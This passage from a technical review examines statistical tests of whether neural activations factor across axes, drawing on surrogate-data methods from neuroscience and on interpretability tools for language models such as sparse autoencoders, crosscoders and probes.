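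4. Project the other 2,000 documents onto these 16 directions at every position, and subtract the average of each entry.
5. Run the tests, taking the cutoffs from simulated datasets of 2,000 standard normal arrays.

An unrestricted covariance for this array has 128 × 129/2 = 8,256 free entries, while a separable one has 36 + 136 − 1 = 171. The likelihood-ratio test needs at least 128 documents, while the whitened tests need only four under Masak and colleagues' condition. Sung and Hoff's slightly looser condition, N > p/q + q/p, allows three. Estimating the mean adds one document to each minimum. With so few documents, the tests would have very little power.

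Simulated cutoffs matter even with 2,000 documents. Mitchell and colleagues' approximation gives the likelihood-ratio statistic a mean of about 8,272 under the null, compared with 8,085 for the chi-square distribution. The difference is about one and a half standard deviations, so the uncorrected chi-square test would reject a true null more than 40% of the time.

T₃, the variance of the whitened eigenvalues, has a sampling bias of roughly pq/N = 128/2,000 = 0.064. The actual bias is closer to 0.063, because fitting the separable covariance removes a little of the noise. This difference is about as large as the standard deviation of T₃ under the null, which is about 0.001, so it is better to subtract the mean of the simulated statistics than pq/N.

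### Effect sizes and multiple layers

Subtracting the bias leaves an estimate of v, the variance of the true core's eigenvalues. The square root of v is easier to interpret, since it gives the typical departure of the whitened variances from one. If T₃ is 0.070, for example, v is about 0.007 and its square root is 0.08, so the whitened variances are typically about 8% above or below one. The p-value would be tiny, because 0.007 is seven standard deviations above what the null predicts. With 2,000 documents, the test has 80% power to detect departures of only 5%.

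Heavy tails inflate this estimate as well as the test statistic, but the analyst can avoid this by leaving out the terms of T₃ that pair a document with itself:

v̂ = (1/(N(N − 1)pq)) Σₙ≠ₘ ⟨Yₙ, Yₘ⟩² − 1

If the whitening used the true factors and the mean were known, the expected value of v̂ would equal v, however heavy the tails of the distribution. Estimating the factors lowers that expected value by about 0.001 in this design. Running the same documents through a copy of the network with random weights would provide a baseline for how much non-separability the architecture produces without training.

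Testing every layer requires a correction for multiple tests. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of layers, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The method remains valid when the tests are correlated, as they will be if all layers process the same documents.

Testing more layers requires more simulations. The usual 999 are enough for the 12 layers of GPT-2. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, so its smallest p-value must be at most 0.000625, which takes at least 1,599 simulations. The same set of simulations can be used for every layer if the layers have the same array shape and number of documents. With thousands of documents, the test may reject separability at every layer. In that case, a plot of √v̂ by layer would be more informative than the p-values.

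## Surrogate-data tests on recordings from brains

Neuroscientists who record many neurons at once also work with arrays, which typically hold the firing rate of each neuron at each time under each condition, such as a particular sound or reaching movement. They look for patterns across the whole population. But neurons respond smoothly over time, similar conditions evoke similar responses, and neurons share patterns of activity. Those regularities along single axes might be enough to produce the population pattern.

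In *Structure in neural population recordings*, Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) proposed checking this with surrogate data, which are artificial datasets that keep chosen statistics of the recording and are otherwise as random as possible. Their main method for generating these datasets is called tensor maximum entropy.

### Tensor maximum entropy

Let Xₜₙₘ be the firing rate of neuron n at time t in condition m, usually averaged over repeated trials. Bondanelli, Deneux and colleagues (2021), in *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex*, describe the method in detail. It has four steps:

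1. Subtract the average of each time, each neuron and each condition. The part removed is an additive decomposition, and the part left over is an array R.
2. Compute one covariance matrix per axis from R. The entry for times t and s is Σₙₘ Rₜₙₘ Rₛₙₘ, and the other two axes work the same way.
3. Consider all probability distributions over arrays that match these averages and covariances in expectation, and choose the one with the highest entropy, a standard measure of randomness.
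4. Run a parametric bootstrap with that distribution as the null model: draw many surrogate arrays and see how often they show the claimed pattern at least as strongly as the recording does.

The analyst can also impose only some of the constraints. Bondanelli and colleagues used surrogates that matched the covariance across times only, across times and neurons, or across times, neurons and conditions. If a pattern is stronger in the recordings than in the first two kinds of surrogate but not the third, the correlations between conditions help to explain it.

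Other nulls preserve different features of the data. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, shuffled whole time courses between conditions, separately for each neuron. They then swapped pairs of conditions until the covariance between neurons was more than 95% similar to the original. This method leaves every recorded value unaltered, whereas maximum-entropy surrogates are Gaussian and can contain negative firing rates. But it deliberately breaks up the relations between conditions, so a pattern that is significant against this null could still be a by-product of those relations.

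### Comparison with a separable covariance

The maximum-entropy null and a separable covariance both use one matrix per axis, but they combine the matrices differently. Each constraint in step 3 adds a term to the exponent of the Gaussian density, and each term involves only one axis. The inverse of the covariance matrix is therefore a sum:

L₁ ⊗ I ⊗ I + I ⊗ L₂ ⊗ I + I ⊗ I ⊗ L₃

For a separable covariance, the inverse is a single product, A⁻¹ ⊗ B⁻¹ ⊗ H⁻¹.

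The strengths of the pattern combinations are uncorrelated under both the maximum-entropy null and full separability, so the maximum-entropy null is weakly separable in Lynch and Chen's sense. Under this null, the variance of each strength has the form 1/(aₚ + bᵣ + cₛ), with one number per axis, whereas full separability requires a product of three numbers.

Suppose, in a two-by-two case, that the covariance matrices of both axes are diagonal, with entries 6 and 3. The separable covariance that fits these totals has variances of 4, 2, 2 and 1. The maximum-entropy distribution with the same totals has variances of about 4.17, 1.83, 1.83 and 1.17. These do not factor, because 4.17 × 1.17 is about 4.9 and 1.83 × 1.83 is about 3.3. A recording that looks just like its surrogates may therefore still have a non-separable covariance.

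A surrogate test can detect interactions in the averages, which don't affect the likelihood-ratio test. The surrogate test uses only one array, which is usually already an average over trials, and subtracts only the additive part, so these interactions stay in R. It detects them only if they change the chosen statistic, and a recording may differ from its surrogates in many ways that the statistic doesn't measure.

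### Rotations in motor cortex

The best-known pattern tested this way is rotational dynamics. In 2012, Mark Churchland and colleagues reported that when a monkey reaches, its motor cortex activity traces rotations in a space with one dimension per neuron. Many researchers took this as a sign that connections within motor cortex generate the movement commands.

To measure rotation, an analyst reduces the neurons to a few principal components, usually six, and fits the equation

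dx/dt = Mx

where x is the vector of component values. M must be skew-symmetric, meaning that Mᵢⱼ = −Mⱼᵢ, which allows only rotations. The R² of this fit, the share of the variance in dx/dt that it explains, measures how rotational the activity is. A second fit with no restriction on M shows how well any linear dynamics would do.

When Elsayed and Cunningham applied their test to motor cortex, the surrogate data also showed rotations, but those in the recordings were significantly stronger. Simpler statistics therefore accounted for only part of the pattern.

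Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, give an idea of how large that part can be. They trained artificial neural networks to control a simulated arm, and in one task the network had to return the arm to its place after a push. The rotational fit to the network's output layer had an R² of 0.55, compared with a median of 0.27 for the surrogates (p = 0.001). The unrestricted fit had an R² of 0.83, compared with 0.49. Since the surrogates reached about half of the R² in both fits, reporting 0.55 without them would greatly overstate the evidence for an interaction.

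A significant result doesn't imply strong rotation either. When the network followed a target moving at constant speed, the rotational fit was significant with an R² of only 0.13. The surrogates take their statistics from the data being tested, so the R² needed for significance changes from one dataset to the next.

### The number of units

Kalidindi and colleagues also examined whether the muscles and joints showed rotations. The simulated arm has six muscles and four joint signals (the angle and angular velocity of the shoulder and elbow), while each layer of the network has 500 units. They found that the surrogate test was unreliable with fewer than about 30 signals. Neural activity that had been significant was no longer significant when they reduced the number of neurons to match the number of muscles or joint signals.

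The remaining neurons behaved as before, so the likely explanation is low statistical power. Smooth responses from a handful of neurons contain few independent values, so R² probably varies widely between surrogates.

Kalidindi and colleagues therefore compared the signals with each other instead of with surrogates. They drew a random set of neurons equal in number to the muscles or joint signals, fitted the rotations to it, and repeated this 1,000 times. In the arm-push task, the fit to the network's muscle activity had an R² of 0.02, far below that of equally small sets of units (p < 0.001), so the muscles clearly lacked rotations. The fit to the joint signals had an R² of 0.39, which was not significantly different from that of the units (p = 0.12), so the joints had rotations.

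The same problem could arise in a language model. A surrogate test that uses the 12 heads of a GPT-2 layer in place of neurons could easily miss a real interaction. However, the threshold of 30 comes from one statistic and one kind of data. An analyst could find how many units the test needs by repeating it on random subsets of a larger set.

### Responses after a sound ends

Many neurons in the auditory cortex respond when a sound stops. Bondanelli and colleagues compared two explanations of these responses, using recordings of 2,343 neurons from three mice that heard 16 sounds.

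In the first, each neuron has a fixed time course of its own, and the sound only sets its strength:

rₙₘ(t) = sₙₘ Lₙ(t)

Here m is the sound. For any one neuron, time and sound factor exactly, as in a single outer product. In the second explanation, the neurons influence one another through a matrix of connections J:

dr/dt = −r + Jr

The sound determines only the neurons' activity at the moment the sound stops, and the connections between neurons determine all later activity. A neuron's time course can therefore differ from sound to sound.

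When Bondanelli and colleagues fitted the models to one sound, the factored model did better, with an R² of 0.75 against the network model's 0.52. One sound is a weak test of factoring, because there is no other sound to compare its time course with. When they fitted all 16 sounds together, the factored model's R² fell to 0.1, while the network model's stayed at 0.52. Allowing for the number of parameters in each model didn't change the conclusion.

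The network model is flexible and might have fitted any smooth, correlated data about as well, so Bondanelli and colleagues refitted it to maximum-entropy surrogates with the same correlations across times, neurons and sounds as the recordings. The model fitted the recordings significantly better, so they contain structure beyond those correlations.

That doesn't show that connections within the auditory cortex produce the responses. In both models, the cortex receives no input after the sound stops, but the real cortex does receive input from the thalamus, and neurons at earlier stages of the auditory pathway also respond when sounds end. Bondanelli and colleagues acknowledge that the cortex could inherit part of the pattern. They suggest comparing responses in related areas, and predict that blocking recurrent excitation in the cortex will weaken the responses if their model is right.

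### Which axis is simplest

In *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles*, Seely, Kaufman and colleagues (2016) compared axes to try to learn more about the mechanism. They compared the number of patterns needed along each axis, as in a Tucker decomposition, rather than the covariance.

They reconstructed each array twice. The first reconstruction describes every neuron as a weighted sum of k "basis-neurons", each a table of conditions by times. The second describes every condition as a weighted sum of k "basis-conditions", each a table of neurons by times. If the first is more accurate for the same k, the array is simpler across neurons. At a single time the array is a matrix, with the same rank along both axes, so the two reconstructions can differ in accuracy only when the analysis includes more times.

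Two simple models show why this might reveal a mechanism. Suppose first that the neurons only reflect outside variables u, such as the features of an image:

x(t, m) = B u(t, m)

With ten variables, ten basis-neurons are enough, however long the recording lasts. The number of basis-conditions has no such limit, because the variables can take a different course in every condition. Now suppose instead that the population follows its own dynamics:

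x(t + 1, m) = A x(t, m), so x(t, m) = Aᵗ⁻¹ x(1, m)

Conditions then differ only in their starting points. Each condition is a weighted sum of fixed tables, one for each dimension of the starting point, so the number of basis-conditions stays the same as the recording gets longer.

All three datasets from visual cortex were simpler across neurons, and all four from motor cortex were simpler across conditions. In a monkey watching 25 film clips, 12 basis-neurons reconstructed the visual cortex data 33% better than 12 basis-conditions did. In a monkey making 72 reaches, 25 basis-neurons reconstructed the motor cortex data 68% worse than 25 basis-conditions did. Seely and colleagues matched the numbers of neurons and conditions before each comparison, so an imbalance between them doesn't explain these results. The preferred axis also stayed the same when they varied the number of basis elements.

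They then ran the analysis on simulated data from five published models of motor cortex. Data from the two models that treat activity as a function of the hand's movement were simpler across neurons. Data from the other three, which rely on strong internal dynamics, were simpler across conditions, as the recordings were. This counts against the first two models, but it doesn't establish any of the other three.

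The result also depends on how much of a system the recording captures. Seely and colleagues simulated a system with 20-dimensional dynamics. When the recorded neurons reflected only three of those dimensions, the array was simpler across neurons, as if outside inputs were driving the system. When the neurons reflected all 20, it was simpler across conditions. Seely and colleagues also warn that strongly nonlinear dynamics could make the result misleading.

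### Tracing a pattern to its source

Even if motor cortex activity follows consistent dynamics, the dynamics need not come from connections within motor cortex. They could arise from a loop in which the cortex moves the arm and the arm sends back sensory signals. Kalidindi and colleagues tested this by training new simulated networks without recurrent connections, the connections between units in the same layer. Activity in these networks could change over time only because their inputs changed.

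The table gives R² for the output layers of the networks and for recordings from monkeys, with p-values from maximum-entropy surrogates in brackets:

| Activity | Task | Rotations only | Any linear dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with recurrent connections | arm pushed | 0.55 (0.001) | 0.83 (< 0.001) |
| Network with recurrent connections | reaching | 0.70 (< 0.001) | 0.83 (< 0.001) |
| Network without them | arm pushed | 0.43 (0.02) | 0.54 (0.3) |
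| Network without them | reaching | 0.46 (0.01) | 0.56 (0.15) |
| Monkey motor cortex, 553 neurons | arm pushed | 0.41 (< 0.001) | 0.50 (< 0.001) |
| Monkey somatosensory and parietal cortex, 219 neurons | arm pushed | 0.49 (< 0.001) | 0.56 (< 0.001) |

The rotations remained significant without recurrent connections, but the unrestricted fit did not. The same activity can therefore pass the test for one pattern and fail it for another. Rotations also appeared in brain areas that process touch and body position, which is consistent with a loop through the arm.

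A significant surrogate test therefore shows that a pattern is more than a by-product of the statistics that the surrogates preserve, but several interactions could have produced it. The debate over the rotations was still open in 2024, when *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* described two leading explanations, one based on internal dynamics and the other on the representation of movement. Kalidindi and colleagues could rule out recurrent connections as a necessary cause in the simulated networks only because they could remove those connections.

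## Measurements in language models

Most published measurements of factorization in language models are shares of variance, correlations or reconstruction errors rather than p-values. They concern whether means are additive, whether tokens are independent, and whether each feature has a single strength, as crosscoders assume. Two of the studies also have implications for whether the covariance is separable.

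### Position and context

The variance-based approach goes back to Song and Zhong, who first posted their decomposition in October 2023. Let hₙₜ be the activation vector of text n at position t in some layer, for N texts of T tokens each. Then

hₙₜ = μ + posₜ + ctxₙ + residₙₜ

μ = (1/NT) Σₙₜ hₙₜ,  posₜ = (1/N) Σₙ hₙₜ − μ,  ctxₙ = (1/T) Σₜ hₙₜ − μ

Since every text has one token at every position, the sums of squares add up exactly:

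Σₙₜ ‖hₙₜ − μ‖² = N Σₜ ‖posₜ‖² + T Σₙ ‖ctxₙ‖² + Σₙₜ ‖residₙₜ‖²

Dividing the last term by the left side gives the share of the variance that an additive model of position and context doesn't explain. Song and Zhong don't report this share. They say only that the remainder, residₙₜ, is "not negligible" and contains information about particular tokens.

They do measure the position term, in GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, after dropping the first token of each text. Their measure is the largest singular value of the position terms divided by that of the centred activations. On web text, it falls in GPT-2 from 1.00 in the embeddings to 0.98 in the middle layers and 0.08 in the last. In Llama 2 it stays near 0.15 in almost every layer. (Their summary table gives GPT-2 an average of 0.31, although the layer-by-layer values average 0.84, so the two tables presumably don't measure quite the same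 thing.)

These ratios compare only the strongest directions, so they don't measure a share of the total variance. Suppose position causes all the variance in one direction, which has a variance of 10, and none in the other 767 directions, which have a variance of 0.1 each. The ratio is then 1, but position accounts for only 12% of the total variance.

Even a known remainder would be hard to interpret, because each text has only one token at each position. The remainder therefore mixes the interaction between position and context with the effect of the particular token at that position. Separating the two requires adding the token as its own factor.

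Song and Zhong also found that position and context terms point in nearly perpendicular directions. The average cosine similarity was about 0.05 in GPT-2, compared with roughly 0.1 for random vectors, though it reached 0.32 in Llama 2. This isn't evidence of additivity, because the remainder can be any size even when the two terms are perpendicular.

Splitting each token's vector into a position term and a content term (everything else) helps explain how attention heads can treat position and content separately. A head's score for a pair of tokens is linear in each token's vector, so the score becomes a sum of four parts: position with position, content with content, and two cross terms. In GPT-2, Song and Zhong found heads that attend to neighbouring tokens because of the position–position part, and heads that attend to identical tokens because of the content–content part. An interaction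 between position and content would appear in the cross terms, which did not dominate in these examples. However, the examples are a handful of heads that Song and Zhong chose as representative.

### Task and current token

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) chose factors that an experimenter can repeat, so that they could measure the interaction separately. They trained small transformers on sequences from three tasks, without labels showing which task each sequence came from. In one experiment, each task was a loaded six-sided die. In another, each task was a Markov chain, a table giving the probability of each next token after each of six current tokens. In a third, each task was a linear regression, in which the model received inputs x and noisy outputs w·x and had to predict the next output.

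They then ran an analysis of variance on the activations, using 1,024 sequences per task. Let mₖₐ be the average activation for task k and current token a, and m the overall average. The task effect θₖ is the average of mₖₐ over tokens, minus m, and the token effect νₐ is the average over tasks, minus m. Two shares summarize the result:

- The residual share is the variance within the task–token groups, divided by the total variance. It is near zero if task and current token together determine the activation.
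- The interaction share is Σₖₐ ‖mₖₐ − m − θₖ − νₐ‖² / Σₖₐ ‖mₖₐ − m‖². It is zero if the group averages are exactly additive.

For the regression task, where tokens are continuous, the interaction share is the part of the explained variance that requires a separate slope for each task. The table gives both shares, in percent, at the end of the sequence, with layers running from early to late:

| Task and layers | Residual share | Interaction share |
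|---|---|---|
| Dice, layers 0 to 5 | 1.2, 2.1, 2.5, 1.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.6, 1.2, 1.3, 0.7, 0.4 |
| Markov chain, layers 0 to 5 | 3.7, 7.1, 2.9, 1.2, 0.7, 0.5 | < 0.1, 0.4, 1.9, 12.5, 42.0, 51.2 |
| Regression, layers 4, 6, …, 14 | 7.5, 8.4, 6.1, 4.3, 4.0, 4.5 | < 0.1, < 0.1, 0.7, 4.0, 8.1, 11.7 |

The residual share falls as the context grows. This makes sense, because the first few tokens don't give the model enough information to identify the task, and its activations at that point still depend on which tokens those were.

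Yan and colleagues interpret the interaction shares as support for additivity because most of them are small, but the shares in the last two Markov layers are large. If the 18 group averages were unrelated random vectors, the expected interaction share would be about 10/17, or 59%, because 10 of their 17 degrees of freedom belong to the interaction. The last layer's share is 51%, so it has almost no additive structure.

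The differences between tasks match how much interaction between task and input the correct prediction requires. A die's next roll doesn't depend on the current one, so predicting it requires no interaction, and the interaction share stays around 1% or less. The regression output w·x is a product of task and input, and the share rises to 12%. In the Markov chain, each combination of task and current token has its own next-token probabilities, and the share rises furthest.

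In a follow-up regression that supports this explanation, Yan and colleagues predicted the Markov activations from the task, the current token and the model's output scores. These predictors together explained 92% to 97% of the variance in every layer. Of the variance that task and token left unexplained, the scores explained 4% to 5% in the first two layers and 86% in the last. Yan and colleagues conclude that the late layers have no genuine interaction between task and token, only components that compute the prediction. But the prediction depends jointly on task and token, so an additive description of these layers is wrong either way. The scores are also a linear function of the last layer's activations, so a good fit there is partly automatic.

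The near-zero interaction in the earliest layers is weak evidence for additivity too. Task identity explained only 3% to 5% of the leftover variance in layers 0 and 1, so there was little task effect to produce an interaction. The evidence is best in layers 2 and 3, where the task's contribution peaked at about 70% and the interaction share was 2% and 12.5%, respectively. Yan and colleagues also recommend these layers for extracting task vectors, the directions that represent each task.

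On some data, the approach fails before additivity becomes an issue. Yan and colleagues trained another transformer on random tokens with a balanced string of brackets scattered among them. The number of brackets still open left 58% to 84% of the variance in the activations unexplained, compared with about 3% for the full sequence of brackets so far. No short summary of the context could account for the activations, so there was no small set of factors to add up.

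All these shares come from small networks and synthetic data. Yan and colleagues also looked for task directions in 12 pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters. In nearly all of them, the activations moved toward the correct direction as the number of examples increased. This result shows that the directions exist, but not that task and token combine additively.

### Independence between tokens

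The case that sparse autoencoders assume independence between tokens rests on their training objective. For activations xₜ, feature directions D and feature strengths zₜ, training minimizes

Σₜ [‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λ R(zₜ)]

where R is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. Lubana and colleagues read this as a search for the most probable strengths given the activations. The squared error is then the negative log-likelihood, and the penalty is the negative log of a prior distribution. Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product:

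p(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

The factors have the same form at every position. Under the prior, the strengths at different tokens are therefore independent, and the number of active features has the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end.

A sparse autoencoder will assign similar features to neighbouring activations if they are similar, so a prior doesn't force the fitted strengths to be independent. But the prior applies the full penalty for a feature at every token, even if the feature was active one token earlier and was therefore easy to predict. The encoder also receives one token's activation at a time, so it can't use the context to resolve an ambiguous activation.

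Lubana and colleagues measured how far real activations depart from this prior in two pretrained models. As a control they used stationary surrogate data, whose statistics don't change with position. They found three departures:

- The intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary, rose steadily with position. In the surrogate data, it stayed nearly constant.
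- The correlation between activations a fixed number of tokens apart depended on where in the text they were.
- The previous 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance of the current activation.

Lubana and colleagues computed the 80% by projecting the current activation onto the space spanned by the earlier ones. Any 500 directions would capture some of the activation, so the 80% should be compared with a baseline, which their plots include. In a model with 2,304 numbers per activation, such as Gemma-2-2B, 500 random directions would capture about 22% of an activation with equal variance in every direction. Massive activations could raise the captured share further, because a few directions then hold most of the variance.

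Correlations between tokens rule out independence but not a separable covariance, since the position factor A can contain any correlations. The rising dimension counts more against separability, because a separable covariance lets the features' covariance differ between positions only in scale, so the number of directions in which the features vary appreciably shouldn't grow.

#### Persistence of individual features

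Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, asked the same question about individual features. Let pⱼ be the projection of an activation onto the direction of feature j. They define the feature's persistence after τ tokens as

Rⱼ(τ) = (E[pⱼ at t + τ | j active at t] − E[pⱼ]) / (E[pⱼ at t | j active at t] − E[pⱼ])

A value of 1 means the projection is still as high as when the feature was active, and 0 means it has returned to its average. The measurements come from one layer of Pythia-160M and one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

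Some persistence is inevitable because the words in a sentence are related. To test whether the wider document also matters, Luo and colleagues built a control text by joining sentences from different documents, which kept each sentence intact but removed the connections between sentences. Persistence faded more slowly in the real documents than in the control, in both models and for both kinds of sparse autoencoder they tried.

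A second experiment tested whether earlier feature strengths help to reconstruct the current activation. Luo and colleagues took the feature strengths from τ tokens earlier, gave each feature a fitted weight, and added the result to the autoencoder's reconstruction. This reduced the error on held-out text, but by less as τ grew. When the earlier strengths came from the shuffled text, the improvement disappeared. The first experiment would be less convincing alone, because a projection can also stay high when another feature with a similar direction becomes active.

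Luo and colleagues also found that features lose their persistence at very different rates. They use this to argue for a new kind of autoencoder, but it is also evidence against a separable covariance between position and feature. Suppose the activations are Gaussian with mean zero and a separable covariance A ⊗ B. The expected activation at position s, given the activation at position t, is then

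E[xₛ | xₜ] = (AₛₜB)(AₜₜB)⁻¹ xₜ = (Aₛₜ/Aₜₜ) xₜ

Whether a feature is active at t depends only on xₜ, so its average projection at s must be Aₛₜ/Aₜₜ times its average projection at t. The feature factor B cancels, so this multiplier is the same for every feature, and all features would have the same persistence curve.

The argument has gaps. Real activations aren't Gaussian, and the curves pool many positions, so features that tend to fire at different places in a text could have different curves even under separability. Some of the spread must also be sampling noise. Still, the shared curve is a specific prediction that an analyst could test by comparing the observed spread with simulations from a fitted separable model.

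#### Autoencoders with memory

At least three new designs relax the independence assumption. Each replaces it with another assumption about time.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that high-level content, such as the topic, hardly changes from one token to the next. They reserve 20% of the features for it and add a term to the training objective. For text n in a batch, the main part of this term is

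−log [exp s(zₙ(t), zₙ(t − 1)) / Σₘ exp s(zₙ(t), zₘ(t − 1))]

where z holds the high-level features and s is cosine similarity. The numerator rewards similar features on adjacent tokens of one text. The denominator penalizes similarity to other texts, which stops the features from becoming constant. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, simple classifiers identified the topic of an exam question, and which question a token came from, more accurately from these features than from those of ordinary sparse autoencoders. They lost little or no accuracy on parts of speech.

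A fixed split between fast and slow features may be too crude. When Luo and colleagues measured persistence in an autoencoder with such a split, the high-level and low-level groups did not separate clearly. In Pythia, the high-level group changed less smoothly than the low-level one. Luo and colleagues were comparing this autoencoder with their own design, so an independent replication would be useful.

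Lubana and colleagues split each activation, rather than the features, into two parts. An attention layer predicts the first part from the preceding tokens, and a sparse code describes the second. The independence prior applies only to the second part, and they acknowledge that it is still an assumption. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, reconstructs Gemma-2-2B activations about as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders do.

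The activations were divided into slow and fast components with equal energy to see what each part captures. The predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow component and 0.18 to the fast one, on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary sparse autoencoder scored about 0.35 and 0.54, so it mainly captures the fast component. The predictable part also had 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's size but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance. Much of it may therefore be a nearly constant offset rather than information about the text.

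The persistent autoencoders of Luo and colleagues give every feature a memory of its own:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

Here aⱼ(t) is the strength computed from the current token, and the reconstruction uses hⱼ(t). Each λⱼ is learned during training. A feature's strength halves in about 7 tokens when λⱼ = 0.9 and in about 69 when λⱼ = 0.99. Most features decayed quickly, and a few decayed slowly.

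The memory changed how the information was organized but did not noticeably improve the reconstruction. Persistent autoencoders explained 73% of the variance in Gemma and 93% in Pythia, compared with 73% and 94% for the best ordinary autoencoders. In sequences spliced together from exam questions on different subjects, a classifier using only the slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as one using features chosen with the subject labels. In a test on records of AI agents, the slow features also retained signs of a malicious instruction hundreds of tokens after it appeared, when the accuracy of the fast features had fallen toward chance.

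This design still treats the features separately, because each feature's memory covers only its own past activations. If a topic activates one feature in its first sentence and a different one in its second, no memory connects the two.

### One strength for all layers

A crosscoder reconstructs the activation of each layer l from a single set of feature strengths zᵢ:

x̂ₗ = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢₗ + bₗ

Only the directions dᵢₗ differ between layers, so if feature i contributes twice as much at layer 9 as at layer 3 for one token, it must do so for every token. For each feature, the table of contributions by token and layer is therefore an outer product of one strength per token and one size per layer. This rules out, for example, a single feature for a fact that the model retrieves at layer 5 in some texts and at layer 12 in others. The crosscoder would need at least two features for that fact, and an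 analyst might mistake them for different concepts.

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, examined whether crosscoder features really span several layers. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight points in the middle of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. They measured coherence, which is the sum of a feature's dependence on each layer divided by its largest dependence on any one layer. It ranges from 1, when the feature depends on only one layer, to 8, when it depends equally on all eight. A feature with a dependence of 1 on one layer, 0.6 on another and 0.1 on each of the remaining six has a coherence of 2.2.

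The average coherence depends on how the analyst measures a feature's dependence on each layer. Earlier work used the length of dᵢₗ, which gives an average above 7. Demou and colleagues instead set one layer's input to the crosscoder to zero and recorded how much the feature's strength changed, which gives an average of about 2.

They call this a failure of the crosscoder, but both numbers may be right. The first describes the layers a feature helps to reconstruct, and the second describes the layers the crosscoder uses to detect it. The residual stream carries information forward, so a feature present at all eight points may be detectable from any one of them. In that case, a low second number doesn't mean the feature is missing from the other layers.

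Demou and colleagues attribute the low value to two properties of standard crosscoders. Nothing links a feature's weights in one layer to its weights in another, and nothing in the training objective penalizes dependence on a single layer. They change both. First, they factorize the weights. The encoder weight for input coordinate j, feature i and layer l becomes

Eⱼᵢₗ = tr(Fⱼ Gᵢ Hₗ)

with one small matrix for each coordinate, each feature and each layer. The directions dᵢₗ have the same structure. This is a tensor-ring decomposition. If the matrices were diagonal, it would be an outer-product decomposition, but full matrices allow the effect of a layer to vary more from feature to feature. Second, they randomly set whole layers to zero during training and still require the crosscoder to reconstruct all of them. A feature that relies on one layer then fails whenever that layer is missing.

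The new crosscoders had 25% to 50% lower reconstruction error than standard ones and about twice the average coherence by the second measure. Classifiers that used their features to detect known concepts scored 10 to 30 points higher on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100. With a language model as judge, 3 to 13 times as many features were rated as having a coherent meaning. Features with high coherence tended to respond to concepts such as US states, while those with low coherence responded to surface patterns such as digits.

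The doubled coherence is the least surprising of these results, because removing layers during training directly rewards it. The factorized crosscoder's lower error is more informative, because a standard crosscoder has unrestricted weights and could represent every solution that the factorized version can. The standard crosscoder's higher error must therefore come from training that fails to find the better solutions.

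The remedy adds more factorization. Each feature still has one strength for all layers, and its weights across layers must now come from a small shared set of patterns. The improvement suggests that these patterns are a useful constraint, but it doesn't show whether a single strength per feature is correct. To test that, an analyst could let each feature's strength vary by layer and measure how much the error on held-out text falls.

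### Probes that use layers and tokens together

A probe is a classifier that predicts a property of a text from a network's activations. Many probes start by averaging over tokens or picking one layer, which discards any information in the combination of token position and layer. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of handling these two axes in probes that had to detect whether LLaMA-2-7B had made up an answer to a question about a given passage. Each answer provided an array of 32 layers × 96 tokens × 4,096 features, and another language model supplied the labels.

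The five probes differ in what they combine first:

| Probe | Treatment of layers and tokens |
|---|---|
| M0 | averages over both, then classifies |
| M1 | averages over tokens, scores each layer separately, and adds the scores |
| M2 | applies attention to all 3,072 layer–token pairs at once |
| M3 | applies attention across tokens within each layer, pools them, then applies attention across layers |
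| M4 | applies attention across layers at each token, then across tokens |

The probes with attention did better than M0 and M1, but the fully joint probe, M2, did not clearly beat those that combine one axis first. M2 had the best average in five-fold cross-validation, but M3 had the best score on the 5,000 held-out test answers among the probes that Salehmohamed and colleagues had finished testing. M3 can relate tokens to each other only within a layer, and it summarizes each layer before comparing it with the others. Its score suggests that this summary keeps most of the useful signal.

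Even if M2 clearly outperformed M1, that would be only indirect evidence of an interaction in the activations. Besides differing from M1 in its access to layer–token pairs, M2 can give some tokens more weight than others, which might help even if a single layer held all the relevant information.

The label can also require a joint probe even when the activations factor perfectly. Suppose one layer carries a random sign u, another carries an independent random sign v, and the label is whether the two agree. The activations are additive and the layers are independent, but a probe that adds separate scores for the two layers does no better than chance. Conversely, if layer and token interact strongly but the label depends on only one layer, a joint probe gains nothing. A fairer comparison would give both probes the same size and the same attention over tokens, and let only one combine layers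 non-additively. That would show whether predicting the label requires an interaction, but it wouldn't measure how much of the activations' variance the interaction accounts for.

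## Training experiments in which the true factors are known

Researchers who generate their own training data know whether a factored description of the data is right. The factors in these experiments are hidden variables in the data, so the results are evidence about whether networks factor at all, not about whether activations factor across token position, layer or head.

### Joint and factored codes

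Most of the data come from hidden Markov models. Each model is in one of a few hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and may move to another state, with fixed probabilities. Someone who sees only the tokens can't know the state, but can assign a probability to each state and update these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every token. This list of probabilities is the belief state, and it contains all the information in past tokens about future ones. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Teixeira and colleagues found that trained transformers encode the belief state linearly, so a linear regression on the activations can recover it.

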